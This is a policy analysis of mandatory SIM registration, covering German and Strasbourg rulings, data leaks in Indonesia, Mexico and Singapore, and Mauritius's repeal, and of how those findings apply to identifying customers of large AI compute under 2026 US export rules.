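The European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Breyer v. Germany* (2020) describes one of the most heavily used systems. German operators must keep their customer files in a form that the Federal Network Agency, the telecoms regulator, can search at any time. A police force or other authority sends the agency an automated request, and the agency returns the matching records. Operators must make sure that they can't detect these searches themselves. The authority doesn't have to give reasons for its request, and the agency checks whether the request is lawful only if it has a special reason to.

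Authorities can also search using incomplete details or similar names, so one query can return people whose only connection to a case is a name like the suspect's. Authorities queried 34.83 million records in 2015, or about 95,000 a day. This shows how broad lawful access can become, but it isn't evidence of abuse, and the two men who brought the case did not claim that anyone had intercepted their calls.

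Tanzania goes further in that operators send subscribers' information to the authorities every month, according to Comparitech, and registration includes fingerprints. Once officials have their own copy, the operator can't refuse an improper request or log who looked up whom. None of the 34 European states that the Strasbourg court surveyed let its authorities keep their own subscriber database.

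### Uses beyond the original purpose

China combines SIM registration with a real-name rule for online accounts. Comparitech explains that people must give a name and phone number to join a social network or chat app, and because the number already belongs to an identified person, nobody can open an anonymous account. This is open policy rather than secret diversion of data by officials, but it extends the register's use well beyond phone lines.

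In a milder example, German law opened the register to the police and intelligence services, and also to the financial supervisory authority and customs officials looking for undeclared work.

Data protection law is the usual defence against such drift, because it can forbid officials and companies to reuse data for a new purpose. Many countries introduced registration without such a law. Theodorou and Yongo found in 2018 that only half of the 147 countries with a mandate had a privacy or data protection framework, which left about 74 without one. By early 2021, 37% of the 157 countries with a mandate, or about 58, still lacked a framework, according to Yongo.

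A privacy law is not enough on its own. Tanzania adopted a data privacy framework in November 2022, but Comparitech still describes the monthly transfers and finds no limit on how long the data may be stored.

### The Indonesian leak

On 31 August 2022, someone using the name Bjorka claimed to have 1,304,401,300 Indonesian SIM registrations and offered them on a hacking forum for $50,000, according to ANTARA, the state news agency. Each entry supposedly contained a national identity number, phone number, operator and registration date. Bjorka gave away two million entries as a sample.

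The communications ministry called in the operators, the civil registry, the cybersecurity agency and the police. The operators and the registry compared the sample with their own databases and reported that it was not the same, though there were similarities in the phone numbers and identity numbers. ANTARA's *Data sampel kartu SIM yang bocor tak sama kata Kemenkominfo* puts the average similarity at 15% to 20%, though one check found only 9%. Semuel Abrijani Pangerapan, a director general at the ministry, said he didn't know whether the hacker had altered the rest of the data on purpose.

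Neither report defines "similarity". If it means that 15% to 20% of the sample entries were genuine, Bjorka had released 300,000 to 400,000 real registrations. The claimed total is more doubtful because it is over four times the number of active subscribers Indonesia has today. Many entries must have been duplicates, fabrications or SIMs discarded long before. The Diplomat's *Bjorka, the Online Hacker Trying To Take Down the Indonesian Government* (2022) still described about 1.3 billion registration details as stolen.

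The meeting did not establish where the data came from. The ministry said it had no application that stored SIM registrations, according to The Jakarta Post's *Ministry denies role in 1.3 billion phone numbers reported leak* (2022). Timmerman's *Sick of data leaks, Indonesians are siding with a hacker* (2022) explains that companies have to share customer data with the home affairs ministry to verify identities, and that several agencies guard different parts of it. After a leak, each can suspect the others. Database checks make a register more accurate, but they also expose the data to more organisations.

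The communications ministry told citizens to change their passwords regularly, but this does not protect people whose identity numbers have leaked. Teguh Aprianto, a cybersecurity consultant, complained that the ministry had promised less spam when it forced people to register in 2018, but that people now had both spam and leaks. Parliament passed a long-delayed data protection law within weeks.

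Indonesia has since added face checks. The communication ministry says operators keep no biometric data and only the civil registry stores population data, according to the Indonesian National Police's *Communication Ministry Ensures Data Security in SIM Registration* (2026). If so, a breach of an operator would not expose face data, but the registry becomes a more valuable target. State databases have leaked too. Timmerman reports that in 2021 a hacker took the identity numbers of 279 million people, some of them dead, from the health and social security agency.

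### Leaks in 2026

Mexico's current register had a security flaw almost as soon as it opened in January 2026. Anyone who entered a phone number on the registration portal of Telcel, a mobile operator, could see the owner's full name, CURP, tax number and email address without a password, according to El Cronista's *Carlos Slim en peligro*. The data stayed exposed for hours. Energy21's *Telcel admite vulnerabilidad en registro telefónico* reports that the company acknowledged a technical vulnerability in the platform's first days. Telcel denied that any data had leaked, according to a headline in El Universal. Energy21's *Solo 3 de cada 10 líneas móviles están registradas en México* reports that the anti-corruption ministry opened an investigation and that another flaw was found in the same platform.

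The admission shows that strangers could look people up, but not how many did. Even a few hours of access matters in a country that adopted registration largely to fight extortion, because a caller who knows a victim's name and identity number is much more frightening than one who has only dialled a number. The damage could have been worse if operators had kept biometric data, but Mexico's rules allow them to use it only for real-time checks and forbid them to store it, according to Sagaón and Chacón (2026), in *Identificación de líneas móviles y datos biométricos*.

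Two Singaporean operators also lost customer data in the autumn. *Personal information of over 23,500 Simba customers leaked in data breach* (Yasmine, 2026) lists names, identity numbers, birth dates and phone numbers among the exposed details. According to Telecompaper's *M1 reports data breach exposing customer personal information*, M1 identified a breach on 30 October that also included home addresses, and did not disclose how many customers it affected. Neither company described the stolen records as its SIM register, and operators would hold contract customers' details even without mandatory registration. The breaches are therefore good evidence that operators lose data, but they reveal little about how much registration adds to the problem.

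### Do people stop talking?

If sources and activists expect officials to identify them, some may stop calling journalists or organising by phone. Patrick Breyer, one of the two men who challenged the German law, writes in *No right to anonymous communications* that whistleblowers, press informants and activists "often fall silent without the protection of anonymity". ARTICLE 19's *European court ruling is blow for ability to communicate anonymously* also warns that identification rules are eroding people's ability to communicate anonymously.

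These statements come from campaigners who took part in the case and are not measurements of behaviour. The effect would be hard to measure, because a source who decides not to call leaves no record. The Institute of Development Studies argues that some Africans leave their SIMs unregistered because they fear surveillance. This suggests that the fear is strong enough to change behaviour, but it does not show how many conversations with journalists have stopped. A survey of reporters before and after a new mandate, with a comparison group in a country without one, would be a reasonable way to find out.

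### Breyer v. Germany

Patrick and Jonas Breyer used prepaid SIMs and campaigned against the retention of telecommunications data. They challenged Germany's SIM-registration law in Germany and then at the European Court of Human Rights, which ruled against them by six votes to one.

Germany conceded that storing the applicants' details interfered with their private lives, so the European Court of Human Rights had to decide whether the interference was necessary and proportionate. It first considered how much the data revealed. Operators had to keep a customer's phone number, name, address, date of birth and contract date. These details don't show whom someone called, when or from where, and officials can't use them alone to track a person or build a profile. The EU's own court had ruled against the blanket storage of traffic and location data in 2014 and 2016, but the human rights court considered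 a list of subscribers much less revealing and called the interference "of a rather limited nature".

Because they rated the intrusion as limited, the judges required less protection against misuse, and they found enough of it in German law:

- Operators delete a record at the end of the calendar year after the contract ends, so it outlasts the contract by one to two years.
- An authority needs its own legal power to request the data, as well as the law that allows their release.
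- It may request only what it needs, and must erase anything it turns out not to need.
- The Federal Network Agency logs each automated search, and independent data protection authorities can inspect the logs.

The court also gave Germany some latitude because European practice varied. Only 15 of the 34 states surveyed made operators store prepaid customers' details.

The judgment leaves open several questions that matter in other countries. The court examined the law as it stood in January 2008, which involved no fingerprints or face scans and did not yet require operators to check identity documents. It declined to decide whether freedom of expression includes a right to use a phone anonymously. It hardly considered leaks, because the Breyers had argued only in general terms that storage increased the risk and had not alleged any technical weakness in the German system. *Breyer* therefore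 gives little support to a government that wants to put its citizens' fingerprints in a register.

### The dissent

Judge Ranzoni, the only dissenter at the European Court of Human Rights, agreed that the stored details were not sensitive in themselves. But he objected that they were the key to sensitive data, since the law was meant to identify the people behind calls and messages. He also thought that a register of every mobile user was comparable to the blanket storage that the EU's court had rejected.

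Ranzoni disagreed mainly about safeguards. No judge or other independent body has to approve a search, and the authority that wants the data decides whether its own request is lawful. The people concerned are not told, so hardly any of them can complain. He doubted that data protection authorities could review about 35 million records a year. Checking even 1% would mean almost 1,000 reviews a day.

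Germany's Federal Constitutional Court had already answered part of this in 2012. It reasoned that the police must know about a call before they can attach a name to it, and that separate rules apply if they want call records. This is a fair reply where the police start from such records, but a weaker one where they copy a number from a leaflet or a seized phone's contact list. The point about independent approval is harder to answer, especially since most of the states in the court's own survey required an order from a court or prosecutor.

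Scholars disagreed about the outcome. Vermeulen (2020), a researcher at Ghent University, thought that the court had chosen the EU precedent that suited it, but that its result was not wrong. The journal article *Adding and Removing Elements of the Proportionality and Necessity Test to Achieve Desired Outcomes* is blunter.

### Rulings in Germany, India and Mexico

In its 2012 ruling on the same law, the German constitutional court allowed operators to store subscribers' details without any suspicion of wrongdoing, but restricted how the state could obtain them. It compared the database to the registers of residents and vehicles. It held that a law allowing the release of data does not entitle anyone to request them, so the legislature has to authorise both the release and the request, which the court called a "double door". It also said that the state may not record nearly everything citizens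 do as a precaution so that it can reconstruct their activities later. In 2010 it had struck down a law that made operators store six months of traffic data, because the law did not ensure adequate security or tight limits on use.

In its September 2018 ruling on Aadhaar, the national biometric identity number, India's Supreme Court quashed a 2017 instruction from the telecommunications department that required operators to re-verify their subscribers through Aadhaar. The majority found that the instruction had no statutory basis and was disproportionate. They reasoned that misuse of SIMs by a few people did not justify intruding on everyone's private life when less intrusive methods were available. India could still require SIM registration by other means.

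The two courts that upheld registration were considering names and addresses, while India's judges and the Mexican Supreme Court, which struck down Mexico's 2021 register, were considering biometrics. Four rulings under different constitutions are too few to establish a rule, and India's also depended on the missing statute. Still, they suggest that collecting biometrics is legally riskier for governments than recording names.

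### Mauritius repeals its rules and replaces them

Mauritius reconsidered its register without a final court ruling. Rules that took effect on 31 October 2023 required everyone to register or re-register by 30 April 2024. Customers had to provide an identity document, proof of address and a colour photograph to be compared with the one on the document, according to Mauritius Times' *Re-registration of SIM Cards*. The idea came from a 2018 inquiry into the drug trade. Mauritius Times' *Upholding Civil Liberties* reports that opponents objected mainly to the compulsory photographs and their possible misuse.

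Shortly before the re-registration deadline in Mauritius, Chief Justice Rehana Mungly-Gulbul temporarily barred the state from cutting off unregistered lines, according to the Expat.com article *Re-registration of SIM cards*. On 27 December 2024 the regulator, ICTA, announced in its *Communique* (2024) that the government had repealed the rules with immediate effect. Operators also had to delete the photographs they had collected, according to Developing Telecoms' *SIM registration starts in Togo but is abandoned in Mauritius*, which describes the reason for the repeal as unclear. Deletion keeps the operators' photographs out of any later leak but doesn't remove copies already made.

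ICTA's *The Telecommunication Directive 1 of 2025* (2025) brought registration back in Mauritius from 1 April 2025 for newly purchased SIMs, about three months after the repeal. Comparitech's list, which shows Mauritius without a mandate, is out of date. The gap was too short to show how ending registration affects phone crime or the price of fake accounts.

The new directive is milder than the old rules. Existing customers don't have to re-register, and nobody has to have a separate photograph taken. But citizens buying a SIM must supply a copy of an identity card or passport, both of which include a photograph. Operators are therefore collecting photographs of customers' faces again, though in a form less convenient for automatic matching.

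### The safeguards compared

The German and Strasbourg rulings depended on how much data operators kept, how long they kept it, who could see it, and who could review its use. The table applies those tests to Germany's rules, as the Strasbourg court described them, and to the different rules of two other countries.

| Safeguard | Germany | Tanzania | Mauritius since April 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
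| Limited data | Name, address, date of birth, phone number and contract date | Personal details and fingerprints | Personal details, with copies of an identity document and proof of address |
| Limited access | Authorities defined by law, each with its own legal power to ask | Operators send records to the authorities monthly | No conditions for official access in the directive |
| Retention | Until the end of the calendar year after the contract ends | No limit | No period in the directive |
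| Independent review | Data protection authorities can check searches afterwards | Authorities need no warrant | Yearly security audit, which does not cover official searches |

Other Mauritian laws may fill some of the gaps. The yearly audit is useful because a certified auditor must confirm that the operator's database and sales points comply with the directive.

Rules on access and review restrain officials but don't stop thieves. Apart from good security, the protections against theft are collecting less data and deleting it sooner. Suppose an operator has 10 million active lines and 3 million close each year. Under the German rule, a closed line's record is kept for about a year and a half on average, so a thief who copied the whole database would get about 14.5 million records. If the operator had never deleted anything, the same theft after ten years would expose 40 million records,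 three-quarters of them for lines no longer in use.

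## Which findings carry over from phone lines to compute

Nobody seems to have compared SIM registration with compute customer identification directly. Whether a finding about SIM registration carries over depends on whether it rests on something that phone lines and compute have in common. One difference is that a register of customers who rent large numbers of AI chips would be far smaller than a SIM register and would consist mostly of companies.

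### Phone lines, small servers and large clusters

Compute customers vary widely. The 2024 US proposal would have covered someone renting one small server, while the 2026 rule and Egan and Heim's scheme concern customers who rent large clusters of AI chips.

| Feature | Prepaid phone line | Small cloud server | Large AI cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | Most adults | Individuals and firms of every size | A small number of organisations |
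| Value of a transaction | A few dollars | A few dollars a month | Millions of dollars |
| Length of use | One call to many years | Hours to years | Weeks or months |
| What the provider already knows | Often nothing about the buyer | Usually an email address and a means of payment | The contracting company, who pays, and how much capacity it uses |
| What the provider can observe | Numbers called, times and locations | Traffic and internet addresses | Chip-hours and the layout of the network, but usually not the work |
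| Substitutes abroad | Foreign SIMs and numbers, often for cents | Many foreign hosts | Foreign clusters, though US rules follow American chips abroad |
| Harm from one undetected offender | Usually a few victims, occasionally a terrorist attack | Anything from a scam to a serious cyberattack | Uncertain, possibly very large |

In most rows of the table, the small server is closer to the phone line than to the large cluster, so the record of SIM registration is good evidence about a rule like the 2024 proposal.

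Large clusters are different. In 2023 only a handful of models had used as much compute as Egan and Heim's suggested threshold. The 2026 limit is lower, and there seems to be no published count of the customers above it. The number of sellers also matters, because dishonest shopkeepers have undermined SIM registers in Indonesia and South Africa. Egan and Heim cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers worldwide with a capacity above 10 megawatts, enough at the time for a large training run. Only a minority of them held AI chips. Even if the number has grown several times over, inspectors could visit the relevant sites, whereas they could never visit every shop that sells SIMs.

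The argument that registration helps police solve crimes applies to small servers but hardly at all to training runs. Police usually consult a SIM register after a crime, starting with a phone number from a victim or a seized handset. Cyberattacks from rented servers leave a similar lead, because the victim's logs often contain an internet address that can be traced to a provider. A harmful AI model has no such identifier, and someone who finds the model in use may be unable to tell which data center it was trained in.

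A rule for large clusters has to have customers screened when they place an order. SIM registers are far too long for that, but officials could realistically look into every company on a list of a few hundred.

But with so few customers, each mistake matters more. If providers correctly identify 199 out of 200 customers (99.5%), the one they miss could still be the only one building something dangerous. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) lists more effective weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the possible results of access to this much compute. How often such harm would occur is unknown, and many of the companies the 2026 rule restricts have ordinary commercial uses for the chips.

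### Checking who owns a company

The finding that unchecked registration is nearly useless should carry over in full. When South African police traced a SIM, they often found a false or incomplete name. A compute provider that records a company's name and address without checking them could leave investigators with the same problem.

The remedy doesn't carry over as easily. Pakistan could match a buyer's fingerprint against a national database with a record for each citizen. No comparable worldwide database shows who ultimately controls each company, so a provider may have genuine documents for a customer and still not know who owns it. Egan and Heim expect honest companies to have ownership details ready, because their banks ask for them, but they also expect some buyers to keep hiding behind shell companies. Because there are few large customers, they suggest a government team could run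 its own investigations and spot checks, and perhaps search the dark web for people reselling large amounts of compute.

A shell company can hide who is buying compute, much as a straw registrant hides who is using a SIM, but it has to keep up the pretence for much longer. A shop assistant sees a SIM buyer for a few minutes, while a compute provider deals with a large customer for months and can see who pays the bills, where staff log in from, and whether usage fits the stated purpose. Egan and Heim also want providers to check anyone to whom the customer sublets its capacity. Otherwise a company could pass every check and then give somebody else access to the chips, much as Indonesian shopkeepers scanned their own faces to register SIMs and sold them.

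### How restricted companies have reached advanced chips

Evasion is the SIM finding with the clearest parallel in compute, though some of what people call evasion in compute was probably legal. Before the 2026 rule, restricted companies could rent chips abroad that they could not buy, and Morrison Foerster calls BIS's assertions about the legal status of those rentals "contestable". The rentals show that restricted companies were willing to go abroad for compute, but they are poor evidence that these companies can get past an identity check, because providers generally didn't have to carry one out.

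Resellers provide better evidence. Stan (2026) reports in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that US officials suspect Megaspeed of passing on Nvidia chips. Johnson cites reports of $12 billion in chip deals between Megaspeed and Nvidia, and says that some of the chips may have gone to China. These are suspicions and press reports, so the amounts are uncertain. Stan describes Megaspeed as Singaporean, while Johnson describes it as Chinese. A provider checking such a customer would have to determine which is correct, and a Singapore certificate of incorporation would not be enough.

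*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), an analysis for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, gives the largest estimate of chips reaching China, at more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips. That is roughly the capacity of 150 data centers of 10 megawatts each. Part of the evidence is public trade data, in which the value of servers China reports importing from Taiwan is 75 times what Taiwan reports sending there. Taiwan records where it ships goods, while China records where they were made, so a Taiwanese server that reaches China through Malaysia appears only in the Chinese figure.

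That gap alone doesn't prove smuggling, because the same trade category includes ordinary servers that anyone may sell to China. But Nanos and colleagues found that the servers arriving through Indonesia and Malaysia were worth an average of $350,000 to $450,000 each, which they think only AI servers could explain. These prices are convincing evidence that AI servers have reached China through those countries, but weaker evidence for the full 1.5 gigawatts, which also rests on private data. Some of the shipments may have been lawful, because BIS began considering licenses for certain chips in January 2026.

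Smuggling limits what customer identification can achieve, because a company that owns a smuggled chip doesn't rent it from a compute provider that could check who the company is. The nearest equivalent for phones is a foreign SIM. Only checks on chip buyers would help, and the 2026 rule requires exporters to carry out these checks. Nanos and colleagues say Chinese companies can also legally build data centers in the United States and use them from abroad, which leaves another gap.

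Black-market prices suggest that restrictions were having some effect before the rule. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China* (Downing, 2026) reports that in early November Nvidia was limiting overseas rentals to Chinese firms, partners faced a 51% quota for non-Chinese customers, and the black-market price of a rack of B300s, one of Nvidia's newest chips, had surged to $2.8 million. Supplies of the weaker chips that China could buy legally were also running short, so the limits on rentals may explain only part of the increase.

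### A 90-day rental at the threshold

For fake accounts, the cost of an untraceable phone number is most of what the buyer pays. To see how different a compute rental is, suppose a company wants to rent at the 2026 limit of 12,000,000 TPP for 90 days. It needs about 758 H100s. On 16 October 2026 an index of completed rentals stood at $2.74 per chip per hour, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). One provider's list price that month was almost the same, $2.73, according to Mills (2026), in *Which GPU for Clef, JEV, and Kolibri*. The calculation is:

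- Rent per hour: 758 × $2.74 ≈ $2,077
- Rent for 90 days: $2,077 × 24 × 90 ≈ $4.49 million

At the median advertised price of $3.53, the total would be about $5.8 million.

The cost of setting up a company varies by country, so these figures are illustrative. A simple company might cost $1,000, equal to 29 minutes of rent. An elaborate structure, with companies in several countries and paid directors, might cost $50,000, equal to about one day's rent, or 1.1% of the total rent.

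Verifying a fake account costs 19 times as much in Japan as in the United States. If stricter checks raised the price of the $1,000 company by the same factor, the renter would pay an extra $18,000, or 0.4% of the rent. That would deter nobody who can afford the rental, so the deterrent effect that the Cambridge researchers attribute to SIM rules doesn't carry over to large compute customers.

A large customer has more to lose if the provider discovers who it is. Suppose the company pays the full $4.49 million in advance, and there is a 20% chance that the provider finds the hidden owner halfway through, cuts off access and keeps the money. The expected loss is 20% of the unused half, or about $449,000, which is nine times the cost of the elaborate company. The customer could reduce this loss by paying monthly, or by saving copies of the half-trained model and finishing it elsewhere. Even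 so, continued checks during the rental are likely to deter more than raising the price of a false identity.

### Who a compute rule would turn away

If every infrastructure customer had to be identified, the findings on exclusion would carry over with small changes. The people at risk would include students, owners of tiny firms, and anyone who needs to run a website without giving a name, such as a dissident publisher. If a provider had 2 million individual customers, 3% of them lacked an accepted document, and half of those couldn't get one in time, the provider would turn away 30,000 people. The share excluded might be lower than for phones, because people who can pay for cloud services online are more likely than average to have identification.

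With a high threshold, hardly anyone would lose service because they lacked documents, since a company that can spend $4 million on chips can produce a certificate of incorporation. But suppliers may turn away customers whom the rule doesn't restrict. Within days of the 2026 rule taking effect, sellers of Nvidia chips had reportedly told neoclouds, the smaller cloud companies that specialise in AI chips, that they would not supply any neocloud that rented capacity to Chinese firms (CNBC, cited in Stan, 2026, *Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms*).

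A Chinese start-up renting eight H100s uses about 1% of the legal limit, but under those terms a neocloud would have to refuse it. The sellers' caution is understandable, because they risk penalties for supplying a data center that goes over the limit and earn little from its small Chinese customers. The rule's wording may make them more cautious. Morrison Foerster describes the limit as applying to the compute a data center provides to restricted "companies", and advises the industry to comment on how capacity is added up. If a site has to count all such customers together, many small ones could take it over the limit.

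Other businesses have reacted in similar ways. Nanos and colleagues cite reports that data center operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their Nvidia chips and that banks have paused loans for related projects. According to a news summary, AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), the firm has tracked $12.58 billion of AI cloud business delayed or cancelled since the rule. That total doesn't separate the customers BIS meant to stop from everyone else. Nigeria had a comparable problem when phone operators barred millions of people who had submitted an identity number, because nobody could verify the numbers in time.

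### Personal data and trade secrets

Identifying every infrastructure customer would create databases with most of the weaknesses of a SIM register. A thief could take millions of people's details at once, and officials could find out who owns an anonymous website.

A register of large compute customers would contain much less personal data than a SIM register. If 200 companies each gave details of 15 directors, owners and senior staff, it would cover 3,000 people. The safeguards that courts have looked for in SIM registers, such as prompt deletion and independent review, would be easy to apply to so few records. An official could read every request for access to the records, which would be impossible with Germany's SIM register. The register would still attract spies, because it would list the home addresses of people who control some of the world's most advanced AI companies.

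The greater risk is to trade secrets. Records of chip-hours show when a developer started a large training run, how big it was and when it ended, and a rival could use them to guess when a new model was coming. Providers already have these records, and some also develop AI models that compete with their customers'. A reporting duty would put the records in government files as well, perhaps with a statement of what the compute was for.

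Egan and Heim describe "proof of training" as a potential way for customers to validate how they used their compute without revealing more than the total. Because it is only a potential method, a rule adopted now could not depend on it. In the meantime, a government could require providers to keep the records and hand them over only when an investigator has grounds to ask.

### Whether the threshold would stay high

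These advantages of a high threshold last only while it stays high, and critics can reasonably doubt that it will, because SIM rules have tended to expand. Japan is extending its mandate to data-only SIMs, and Indonesia has added face scans to a system that began with identity numbers.

American compute rules don't yet show a clear trend. The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 let exporters send each recipient up to 26,900,000 TPP of chips per calendar year under an exemption for small amounts, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker (2025). That is about 1,700 H100s, more than twice the 2026 limit. But the difference doesn't show that officials lowered a threshold, because the 2025 exemption counted chips shipped to a recipient over a year, whereas the 2026 limit counts compute that a data center supplies to restricted customers.

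In the preamble to an earlier compute rule, the Diffusion Rule, officials also assured companies that it would affect only the most advanced AI and not the vast majority of AI technology. The Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA, 2025) replied that this was "simply incorrect". Its members sell chips and had a financial reason to object, but their reaction shows that a promise to regulate only the frontier doesn't settle who will bear the costs.

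A rule can also expand without any change to its threshold. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security made some chip exports to China conditional on customer checks against unauthorised remote access, and in November it extended the duty to check customers to data centers. The Secretary of Commerce can also add countries to the five where most advanced chip shipments now need a license.

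As computing gets cheaper, a fixed threshold can cover more customers. If the price per unit of computing halved every two years, the $4.49 million rental would cost about $1.1 million after four years and $280,000 after eight. Universities and medium-sized firms could then reach the threshold.

Recent prices have not followed that pattern. A B200, a newer Nvidia chip, rented for $9.52 an hour in late November, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). If a B200 is twice as fast as an H100, about 380 would reach the threshold, and renting them for 90 days would cost $7.8 million. The comparison is rough because the H100 and B200 prices come from different measures, but it does not suggest that the threshold will soon apply to small customers.

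Worry about drift is a good reason to limit officials' discretion. A law could state the threshold's purpose, require the government to publish each year how many customers are above it, and make any lowering of the threshold expire unless lawmakers renew it. These limits would not guarantee restraint, but they would make an expansion visible.

### Whether customers can split their orders

A customer can stay below a high threshold by dividing its work among providers. Under Egan and Heim's scheme, a developer that split a threshold-sized project equally among three providers would reach only a third of the threshold at each, so no provider would receive even the 50% warning.

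The 2026 rule counts linked data centers together. Splitting an order across unlinked sites is more practical for small orders than large ones. A restricted company could stay below the limit by spreading 2,000 H100s over three unlinked sites, but it would need 27 sites for 20,000. Each extra supplier means another contract and another chance that someone will ask who owns the customer.

The type of work matters even more. Training works best on one large cluster, though that advantage could shrink if training across distant sites improves. Running a finished model is much easier to divide, because separate data centers can serve different users without communicating. A high threshold is therefore a reasonable obstacle to large training runs but a weak one to running models, although BIS wants its rule to restrict both.

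A limit on SIMs per person works only if someone can count each person's SIMs in one place, and compute providers would likewise have to pool some information about their large customers. US competition authorities have said that a well-designed system for sharing information about cyber threats is unlikely to raise concerns, and Egan and Heim find this precedent hopeful. But customer lists are more sensitive than warnings about hackers, because rivals could use them to poach business. A regulator that collected only the largest customers' totals could detect customers splitting their use among providers without showing one provider's list to another.

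### What a compute rule should measure

Governments introduced SIM registration without deciding how to judge whether it worked. They could easily avoid that mistake with a compute rule, because it would cover so few customers.

Measuring how well compute providers identify restricted customers requires at least two error rates. The missed-customer rate is the share of restricted customers that providers fail to identify, and the false-match rate is the share of unrestricted customers that they flag. Suppose 20 of 1,000 large customers have a restricted owner. If providers catch 80% of those 20, they find 16 and miss 4. If they also flag 5% of the other 980, they add 49 unrestricted customers. Only about a quarter of the 65 flagged customers would then have a restricted owner.

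A government could call those 65 refusals a success, much as the Philippine police credited SIM registration with a fall in cybercrime. Without the error rates, nobody outside the government could tell that most of the refusals were mistakes or that a fifth of the intended targets got through.

| Measure | How to obtain it | Sign of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Missed customers | Test orders by inspectors using hidden owners, and full investigations of a random sample | Test customers regularly get the chips |
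| False matches | Independent review of a sample of flagged customers | Most turn out to have no restricted owner |
| Cases opened | Yearly count by the regulator, with the outcome of each case | Many reports but few confirmed violations |
| Customers refused | Providers' counts, by size of order and reason | Many refusals far below the threshold |
| Orders just below the threshold | Billing records | An unusual number of customers at 90–100% of the limit |

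Customers the checks miss are the hardest to count, because successful evaders don't appear in the records. Test orders placed by inspectors give the most direct estimate, although inspectors may be better or worse at hiding than real offenders. Orders just below the threshold are easier to study. If orders from customers with restricted owners cluster at 11.9 million TPP and other customers' orders don't, the limit is changing behaviour, and some of the restricted customers may be getting the rest of their compute elsewhere.

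The regulator also needs a baseline. BIS gave no figure for the computing power involved when it announced the 2026 rule, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Rule Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing Abroad* (2026). Until the license deadline in February 2027, BIS could ask data centers how much compute each of their large restricted customers is using. After the deadline, some of those customers will have left, and it will be much harder to find out how much they were renting.
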